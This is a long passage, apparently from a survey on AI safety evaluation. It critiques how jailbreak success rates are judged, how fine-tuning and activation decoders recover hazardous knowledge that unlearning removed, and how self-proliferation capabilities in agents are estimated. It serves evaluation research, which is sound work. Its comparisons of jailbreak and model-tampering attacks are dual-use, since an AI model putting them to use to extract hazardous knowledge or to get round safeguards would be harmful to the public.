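|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers that translation had obtained from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker. The classifier gave translation a much higher score than the third judge did and DeepInception a much lower one, so the two differ in more than strictness.

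Newer judges agree with people more often, though they still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, counted 5.8 percent of the failures in the first set as successes and 3.9 percent in the second. The team that built JADES had also built the first set, but not the second. The judge from JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, classified 85.5 percent of the second set correctly. Calling every answer a failure would have been correct 78 percent of the time, because only 73 of the 330 answers were successes. About a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

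Repeated attempts increase the effect of these errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 5.8 percent of its answers. If each request gets ten attempts, one flagged answer counts as a success, and the errors are independent, the measured success rate will be about 45 percent. Errors on the same request are probably related, which would make the rate less inflated.

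The success rate also depends on the score an answer needs to count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so an answer rated 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness just fails, while one rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and passes. JADES uses a threshold of 0.25 on its own scale, and Mu counted answers that people had labelled partly successful as successes.

### Wrong answers and the jailbreak tax

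Even a strict judge usually can't tell whether a dangerous answer is correct. The StrongREJECT formula gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, but instructions can be specific and convincing and still be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how often jailbroken models get things wrong by using harmless questions with known answers, which the models had been made to refuse.

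In one experiment, they instructed a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to refuse all mathematics. It then refused 99.6 percent of a set of school maths problems. They attacked it with several jailbreaks, counted any answer other than a refusal as a success, and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as

(B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. The original model got 93.9 percent of the problems right. PAIR, the jailbreak that Glukhov and colleagues used for comparison, had a tax of up to 91 percent on these problems, which leaves an accuracy of roughly 8 percent.

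An attack that cancelled the instruction to refuse did not lower accuracy, which showed that the instruction had not damaged the model's ability. The tax was no lower for larger models, and it was not consistently higher for harder problems. Nikolić and colleagues also found the tax when they relied on a commercial model's own safety training to produce refusals. They reworded maths problems to sound dangerous without changing the answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 percent of them. Two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99 percent of the time, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26 percent compared with its accuracy on a harmless rewording.

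Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, so ranking attacks by success rate can put a less useful attack first. Suppose a model is normally right 90 percent of the time. An attack with a 90 percent success rate and an 80 percent tax gets correct answers to about 16 percent of the questions. An attack with a 40 percent success rate and no tax gets correct answers to 36 percent.

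Souly and colleagues had found similar losses by applying 37 jailbreaks where there was no refusal to overcome. They tested forbidden requests on a model without safety training, and harmless exam questions on GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to reduce answer quality the most.

Developers shouldn't rely on this loss for protection, because some of the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested caused almost none, and an attacker can choose those. They also cite AgentHarm, an earlier test of AI agents that found little loss, though it used only one jailbreak. The loss may also have shrunk since then. The title of a later paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), contradicts the idea of a large general loss.

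### Failures that give most of the answer away

A success rate can also understate what an attacker gets, partly because testers often try each request only once. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model, and none succeeded on the first attempt according to any of the three judges. After 100 attempts each, half had produced at least one answer that counted as harmful under the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the share at about 42 percent. Testing one attack at a time can also understate the risk. No single jailbreak in the tests by Souly and colleagues averaged more than 0.74 on any of three models, but an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95.

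A yes-or-no judge also gives no credit for a partial answer. In *Measuring the LEAK*, Staples, Cook and Hakak (2026) propose dividing the attacker's goal into weighted components and scoring how far the answer exposes each one. LEAK stands for "Level of Exposed Actionable Knowledge".

Suppose a bakery's chatbot has instructions to keep a cake recipe secret. When a customer asks for the recipe, the chatbot declines to share it but goes on to discuss the cake in some detail. The simplest way to score the reply is to assign a weight to each component of the recipe, multiply it by the share of that component the reply exposes, and add up the results.

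| Component | Weight | Share exposed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Quantities | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Order of mixing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Oven temperature and time | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.80 |

A judge that requires the complete recipe records a failure, even though an experienced baker could probably work out the rest. If the chatbot does the same with twenty recipes, the ASR is 0 and the average score is 0.80.

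*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks on three commercial models succeeded 22.6 percent of the time when each attack was counted as either a success or a failure, but scored 52.7 percent when partial disclosure received credit.

Someone still has to judge how far each component is exposed. Staples and colleagues tried this with 41 components of goals such as phishing and car theft. Measures of text similarity were poor at distinguishing malicious content from harmless discussion of the same subject. Language models did better, correctly separating components that should score high from those that should score low 80 to 98 percent of the time, with the best model right on 40 of the 41.

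A score of this kind ignores what the attacker already knew, so despite its name it doesn't measure information leakage. Most people could guess that a cake contains flour, eggs, sugar and butter, so the 0.40 for ingredients may correspond to almost no reduction in uncertainty. The measure that Glukhov and colleagues proposed does account for prior knowledge. Adding up components also assumes that each is useful without the others. If the cake always collapses unless the baker knows one unusual mixing step, a reply that omits only that step scores well but is of little use.

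### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them, even when the samples are large. They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients survive for two years on a new drug and 40 percent survive for three years on the old one. It would be a mistake to conclude that the new drug is better, because the survival periods differ. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer is the same kind of mistake.

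Their first condition for a meaningful comparison is that the two rates estimate comparable quantities. The tester should state what counts as harmful, what range of requests the test represents, what the attacker can do, and how the results of several attempts are combined. The second condition is that the test measures those quantities accurately.

A test can fail the second condition because its requests aren't harmful. One widely cited set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps. Models had "success" rates of 31 to 52 percent on the set without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

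A judge that makes different errors on different models can also create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate for single attempts, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

ASR = sα + f(1 − α).

In one of their examples, two models both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each model's answers, yet the measured rates are 46 percent and 60 percent. This happens, for instance, if the judge flags 76 percent of the first model's harmful answers (s) and 16 percent of its harmless ones (f), but 90 percent and 30 percent of the second model's. A tester who knows s and f for each model can calculate the true rate as α = (ASR − f)/(s − f), which gives 50 percent in both cases. To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of answers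 from every model and type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each, and say that studies rarely do.

Their argument doesn't apply to testers who only want to find weaknesses, since a developer can act on a single harmful answer without knowing how often the model would give one.

### From a success rate to leakage or uplift

Even an accurate success rate measures only how often a model produces forbidden answers under stated conditions, not information leakage or realised harm. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a high score "is not evidence of realized harm" and that a low one does not guarantee safety.

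To make the test measure leakage, an evaluator would have to estimate how each answer changes the attacker's beliefs, as Glukhov and colleagues did. The evaluator would have to include refusals and partial answers, since they can also change those beliefs. A forbidden answer that the attacker already knew would count as a success in the original test but leak nothing.

Measuring uplift would require people or agents to attempt a task with and without the model's answers. Suppose 15 percent of people complete a task with a search engine, and 20 percent do so with a correct answer from the model as well. If a jailbreak has a 60 percent success rate and half the answers it gets are correct, 30 percent of the people who use it have a correct answer. If refusals and wrong answers neither help nor hurt, 16.5 percent of the people who use the jailbreak complete the task, an uplift of 1.5 percentage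 points.

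## Hazardous knowledge that unlearning hides or removes

A jailbreak can get hazardous information out of a model only if the model has it. Some researchers have therefore tried to delete hazardous knowledge instead of training models to refuse questions about it. Unlearning is extra training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model and leave the rest intact. However, it may only stop the model from using the knowledge in answers, while leaving it in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Someone who asks ordinary questions can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

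### Near-chance scores on WMDP

Researchers often test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the set of questions that Glukhov and colleagues used to measure leakage. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options and covers knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a component of it, because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers. The first version had 4,157 questions. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

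Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The first claim is doubtful for a model that has been through unlearning.

Their own unlearning method changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it reads a text. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text in the direction that separates the prompt "You are a novice" from "You are an expert", and penalises any change to the activations for harmless text. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent in cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, but the model lost much of its ordinary knowledge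 of virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers based on weighted sums of the model's activations, on half the questions. The probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half. The researchers then tried the jailbreak GCG on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Before unlearning, GCG got answers from a larger model in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, the same model still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps. The researchers concluded that the method did more than mask the information. Two questions and one jailbreak are weak evidence for that conclusion, and later tests contradicted it.

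### Retraining on some of the deleted facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of mutual information. If A is the answer to a question and W is the weights after unlearning, the answer is gone only if

I(W;A) = 0.

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If unlearning removes this fact, the weights after unlearning should be the same as if the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, apart from the randomness of training.

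Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test whether an attacker can recover the facts. They randomly divide the facts that unlearning targeted into five groups, retrain the model on four, and test it on the fifth. If unlearning has only suppressed the model's knowledge of a subject, retraining on some of the facts may restore the others.

The test works only if learning some of the facts doesn't help a model work out the rest. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. If the model gets the second date right after retraining on the first, that date must already have been stored in it. WMDP didn't meet this condition because some of its questions overlapped. Two were almost identical questions about the software of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and retraining on one would teach the answer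 to the other. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered the biology and cybersecurity questions, keeping only 785 of 3,260.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One was RMU, a later method from Li and colleagues that also disturbs activations. The three sets of facts were the filtered WMDP questions, the years of historical events, and questions from MMLU. In each case, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88 percent for every method and all three sets of facts, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent.

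The 88 percent recovery rate overstates how much knowledge remained, because the ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent corresponds to a score of about 53 percent. Guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, so the unlearned model has kept about 79 percent of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 42 percent.

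Most of the knowledge still remained. Accuracy after retraining on the historical dates stayed high even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent.

The results were different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays for made-up people and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are easier to remove, so tests that use invented facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from a model's original training. To check that the facts used in retraining were independent of those tested, they also retrained a model that had not previously seen any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2 percent, not far above chance.

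In another check, the researchers made sure the facts stayed in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then applied unlearning only to that half, so unlearning did not change the first half, which contained the facts. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent after unlearning and returned to 83 percent after retraining.

A good score after retraining proves that the weights contained information. By Fano's inequality, a model that answers 60 percent of four-option questions correctly has at least 0.4 bits of information about the average answer, if the options are equally likely beforehand. A score of 25 percent proves nothing, since the model could still hold all 2 bits. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack might fail if each fact were hidden in a different place. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard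 to divide into independent facts.

### Altering a model to anticipate better prompts

Most attackers can't retrain a commercial model, but a developer can retrain it to estimate what a better prompt might bring out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3, using five attacks that change the prompt and six that change the model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight unlearning methods.

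| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, was especially effective. Che and colleagues used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step with 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most robust method, but its models often produced text that was not fluent, so this robustness was of little practical use.

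The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models came from the same original model, and most were snapshots from different stages of eight training runs, so the results are weaker evidence than 65 independent tests would be.

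Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers without keeping the facts in them separate from the facts in the test, so some of the gain could be new learning. But 64 examples seem unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge was probably already in the model.

Newer methods have the same weakness. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the models that looked best before retraining tended to regain the most, partly because a model that has lost little has little to regain. Two versions of Zephyr with near-chance scores gained 28 and 27 percentage points. In another case from the paper, unlearning had damaged a model so badly that retraining partly repaired its general abilities instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. A rise in score is therefore not always a sign of hidden knowledge.

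Ordinary WMDP scores no longer distinguish between the methods in some comparisons. *SAUL* (2026) tuned every method it compared until accuracy was close to 25 percent, and the averages differed by less than half a percentage point.

### Information an attacker can use

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers WMDP scores by redirecting activations while the model is running. This reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent without changing the weights or the information they contain.

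Mutual information can't register this change because it assumes an attacker without limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that attacker with one who has a limited set V of prediction methods. The attacker's remaining uncertainty about the answer A after seeing the weights W is

H_V(A|W) = the minimum, over methods f in V, of the average of log₂(1/f(A|W)),

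where f(A|W) is the probability that the method gives to the right answer. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty,

I_V(W→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|W),

where H_V(A) is the lowest uncertainty the attacker can reach without seeing W. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. Perceived information, from chip testing, is similar but depends on one particular model of the leak instead of the best in a set.

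Computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting intercepted messages increases the usable information about an enemy's plans without changing the mutual information.

Retraining an unlearned model on facts independent of those in the test is similar to decryption, because it adds no information about the test facts but lets people retrieve stored answers by asking for them. Suppose someone relies on the model's choice among four equally likely options, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. With the table's scores for Representation Rerouting, that person gets 0.0004 bits of information per question from the unlearned model, 0.003 after the best prompt attack, and 0.54 after the best attack on the model itself, compared with 0.64 from the original model.

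The choice of V also explains why the linear probes found so little. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can contain a lot of information in a form that simple predictors can't use. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues trained a more capable decoder on the activations at each layer and had it write answers to new questions. In one case, the unlearned model answered 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from an earlier layer. They report substantial recovery on WMDP and two other benchmarks, and severe leakage where linear probes had suggested unlearning worked.

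Reisizadeh and colleagues also describe how a model's activations could hold information that never shows up in its answers. The model's last layer gives every possible next word a score, and only the differences between scores affect which word is chosen. If the information is stored as a change in the activations that raises every score by the same amount, it doesn't affect the output.

Their theorem that output leakage can be zero while the activations retain any amount of information is less convincing than the decoder experiments. The theorem measures what the output reveals to someone who already knows the prompt, but doesn't apply that condition to the activations. Given the prompt, the output of a model with fixed weights depends only on chance, so output leakage by this measure is zero even if the model answers every question correctly.

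Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure the information about a text that remains in a model's activations after unlearning. They report that models with more of this "residual knowledge" are more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct deleted data. However, this information is about whether the text was among those to be forgotten, not what it said. Deeb and Roger had rejected tests of this kind for assessing misuse, because an attacker wants the answer and doesn't care which documents the model learned it from.

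### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights by removing texts related to biological threats from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. In one version they removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 percent of the data. In another, a small language model reviewed some of them and restored those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

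The researchers first had to fix the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the questions right. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50 percent, so a model could do almost as well without knowing any biology. They made one set of 868 questions by removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. For a second set of 1,076, they never showed the model the options together and measured the probability it gave each answer separately.

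The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times what earlier protections could withstand. If a model without the knowledge is slow to learn it from thousands of papers, a model that recovers it within 16 steps, as in Che and colleagues' tests, had probably kept it. The comparison isn't exact, because Che and colleagues used a stronger model.

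Filtering was less successful against attacks that changed the model's activations. These attacks worked surprisingly well when the model was shown all four options together, but not when it evaluated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks improved how the model guesses.

### Released weights and guarded services

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and retrain them, and the developer can't recall the copies. The evaluator should therefore measure how much knowledge an attacker can recover, starting with the strongest retraining the evaluator can run, and report how much computation and data the attack used. A near-chance score under ordinary questioning is a poor measure of the danger. The 10,000 steps took O'Brien and colleagues only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the computing power required would hardly stop a serious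 attacker. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, given what WMDP cost to develop.

A company that keeps its weights private can filter questions and answers and watch for suspicious users, so the relevant measure is how often attackers succeed with realistic access. Measuring how much knowledge can be recovered would make nearly every unlearned model look unsafe, including models whose knowledge no outsider could reach. Deeb and Roger concede that removing information is more than safety strictly requires, but they prefer it as a goal because testers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks. Retraining tests can provide a safety margin against prompts that nobody has tried yet. They matter more if the company lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone could steal the weights.

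A service can also help an attacker with knowledge that its model doesn't store. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces, stopped models from using the abstracts. However, no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore score highly even if its weights contained nothing hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a model would probably provide little uplift, because a person could use the same search engine without it.

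## Measuring an agent's shortfall in bits of expert help

A model can be dangerous because of the actions it takes as well as the information it can provide. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, use tools and respond to the results. Evaluators test agents on long tasks such as setting up a server, and an agent may fail the hardest of these every time.

An agent that fails all of 100 attempts may have a success rate of 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. With 95 percent confidence, the failures rule out only success rates above about 3 percent, since an agent with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one success if the rate is 1 in 200, but a 0.1 percent chance if it is 1 in a million. Ruling out rates above 1 in a million by direct testing would take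 about three million failures in a row.

Evaluators also want to know how close a failing agent is to succeeding, because long tasks can become feasible suddenly. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80 percent of the time completes the task about once in 87 attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that this jump can look like the sudden emergence of a new ability.

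### Multiplying milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate low success rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The simpler one splits a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. A person prepares the starting point for each milestone by completing the earlier ones. The evaluator counts how often the agent gets from there to the next milestone, and multiplies the results:

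P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂|M₁) × … × P(Mₖ|Mₖ₋₁).

Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one time in ten, so it completes the task once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred attempts at the whole task would have a 90 percent chance of producing no successes. A hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about ten successes at each, and multiplying the three success rates would give an estimate for the whole task that is typically off by about half the true value. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate less precise, provided the milestones are necessary and the evaluator makes as many attempts at each one as they would have made at the whole task.

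Phuong and colleagues used the method to study self-proliferation, an agent's ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. The tasks included installing a Bitcoin wallet and setting up a language model on a cloud server. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that one task, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and that two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each one. Phuong and colleagues nevertheless put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700.

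The calculation assumes that, before the test, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate is 1/12 for one milestone and (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 21,000, for all four. The 1 in 2,700 figure is the upper end of a 97.5 percent interval around that four-milestone average.

Most of this precision comes from assuming that the agent must overcome four separate obstacles. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a more cautious bound that allows successes at different stages to depend on one another in any way. Under that bound, 40 failures spread over four milestones limit the success rate to about 9 percent, about the same as 40 failures at the whole task. The evaluator can also lower the estimate just by dividing the task into more milestones. Ten failures at each of eight milestones would give an average estimate of 1 in 430 million.

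Dependence between milestones could mislead an evaluator. Suppose an agent finds a workable approach in one run out of ten and then passes all four milestones, but passes none in the other nine runs. Its true success rate is 10 percent. But if the evaluator starts fresh runs at each milestone, the agent will pass each one 10 percent of the time, and multiplying the four rates will give 1 in 10,000.

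### Counting an expert's choices

When an agent never passes a milestone, the evaluator can measure how much help it needs. In expert best-of-N, the model proposes N actions at each step, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then selects the first action they think will make progress. Phuong and colleagues counted these choices in bits.

The idea comes from entropy. Picking one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so ten such choices take 20 bits. An agent choosing at random would get all ten right with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If two of the four options would have worked at each step, its chance would be 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But the expert still picks one option out of four each time, so counting 2 bits per choice gives 20 bits in both cases.

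Phuong and colleagues used a formula that depends on the position i of the chosen action in the list:

bits = log₂(i(i + 1)).

Selecting the top action takes 1 bit, the second 2.58 bits, the third 3.58 and the fourth 4.32. The total converts back into a success rate of 2^−bits. An agent with several good options needs fewer bits on average, since one of them is likely to be near the top, but the reduction is far too small. The table applies the formula to the example above, assuming that the four options appear in random order and that one bad choice makes the attempt fail.

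| Options that work at each step | True success rate | Average bits for ten choices | Success rate implied by the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 28.7 | 1 in 445 million |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 19.6 | 1 in 790,000 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 in 18 | 14.0 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 4 of 4 | always succeeds | 10.0 | 1 in 1,024 |

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method to importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. The evaluator makes the event more common, then corrects for this by multiplying each success by a weight. The weight is the original probability of what happened divided by its probability under the new conditions. If nearly any action would make progress, the expert's help changes little and the weight should be close to 1, but the bit formula never gives a weight above 1/2.

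They also argue that no formula could reliably convert these bits into success rates. Suppose an evaluator adds ten trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world". Each step adds at least 1 bit, so the implied success rate falls by a factor of at least 1,024, although the agent's real chance of success hardly changes. With enough trivial steps, the easy task would need as many bits as a hard one.

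*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, gives expert bits for three models on ten of the self-proliferation tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed from start to finish | Tasks with every milestone passed separately | Milestones passed | Expert bits for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
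| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

Taken literally, 11,046 bits would mean that Gemini 1.5 Pro's chance of completing all ten tasks was one in a number with more than 3,300 digits, which isn't a believable estimate. The totals may be so large partly because, when expert selection also failed, Phuong and colleagues used the probability that the model would write out a human solution word for word.

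The bits are more useful for comparing models, and here they give the same ranking of the three models as the milestone counts. But a comparison requires the same tasks and equally good experts. An expert who overlooks a workable action near the top of the list makes the agent look weaker than it is.

### Checking the estimates against real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for direct measurement. The tasks had two to eight milestones each and involved programming, logic and arithmetic. Several came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone, starting from the agent's own successful work on the previous one. For the expert method, they ran each task three times,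 with 16 proposed actions at each step.

The table shows seven of the ten tasks. The first results column counts all runs with the right final answer, and the second counts only those that also got every intermediate answer right in the expected order.

| Task | Right final answer | Every milestone right | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
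| Debugging a program | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Volume of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were good when the agent had to follow the prescribed path, with the measured success rate falling within the method's 97.5 percent interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate was above the interval for seven of the ten.

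Two of those seven misses were small enough to be chance, since the measured rates also come from only 100 runs each. The errors were large for some tasks because the agent could succeed by a route that the milestones didn't allow for. In the freon task, the agent got the final answer right in 91 runs, but only 58 of them followed every milestone. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow with more complex tasks. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the errors in any order.

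For most tasks, the milestone estimate was too low by a factor of two or less, which an evaluator could allow for with a safety margin. The exception was the script task, where the agent succeeded in 3 percent of runs but the estimate was 0.1 percent. Three successes are too few to be strong evidence, but this was the only task where success was rare, and the method is meant for rare successes. Only seven of the 100 attempts at the first milestone had succeeded, and their poor work made the next milestone harder. When the team restarted the second milestone from a human solution, the estimate rose to 4.3 percent, so the choice of starting point can make the estimate too low or too high.

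The expert method did much worse, with estimates that were too low for every task and had little relation to the real success rates. Repeated doubling, in which the agent submits a number, doubles it and submits the result, shows why. The method counts at least 1 bit for each of the task's eight steps, so even a perfect agent's estimated success rate can be no higher than 1/256, or 0.4 percent. The agent got that estimate but completed the task 96 percent of the time.

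Both methods therefore tend to make an agent look less capable than it is, so an evaluator shouldn't treat their results as upper limits.

### What a failed attempt costs the agent

A success rate for one attempt also doesn't measure how likely an agent is to succeed if it keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that this depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an agent has to pass k milestones, passes each with a small probability p, and can make B attempts, where each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about Bpᵏ. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, its chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

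They applied this to the ten failures at each milestone of "Implement paper". At 97.5 percent confidence, those failures imply that the chance of completion stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts if the agent starts over each time. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the limit holds for only 10.

The gap is even wider for larger budgets. The failures are consistent with a success rate of about 8.8 percent at each milestone. At that rate, an agent with 100 attempts would finish less than 0.6 percent of the time if it started over on every attempt, and about 98 percent of the time if it kept its progress. Real agents can often save files and resume work, so a limit that assumes a complete restart could be badly wrong.

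The limits also assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the test itself can't check this assumption, which would be wrong if the agent learned from its mistakes. The limits would also fail if the agent found a way around a milestone.

### Better estimates of rare events

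Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods from other fields that study rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling, which physicists use in simulations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied this method to harmful text.

The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, copies those in promising groups, and drops some from crowded groups. Each answer has a weight, and copying or dropping answers doesn't change a group's total weight. Suppose 2 out of 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, look promising. If the method replaces those 2 with 50 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.02 / 50, or 0.0004. If 5 of the copies end in the rare event and no other answers do, the estimated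 probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent.

Unlike the expert's bits, these weights correct exactly for the extra attention that promising answers receive. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, although poor grouping makes individual estimates less precise.

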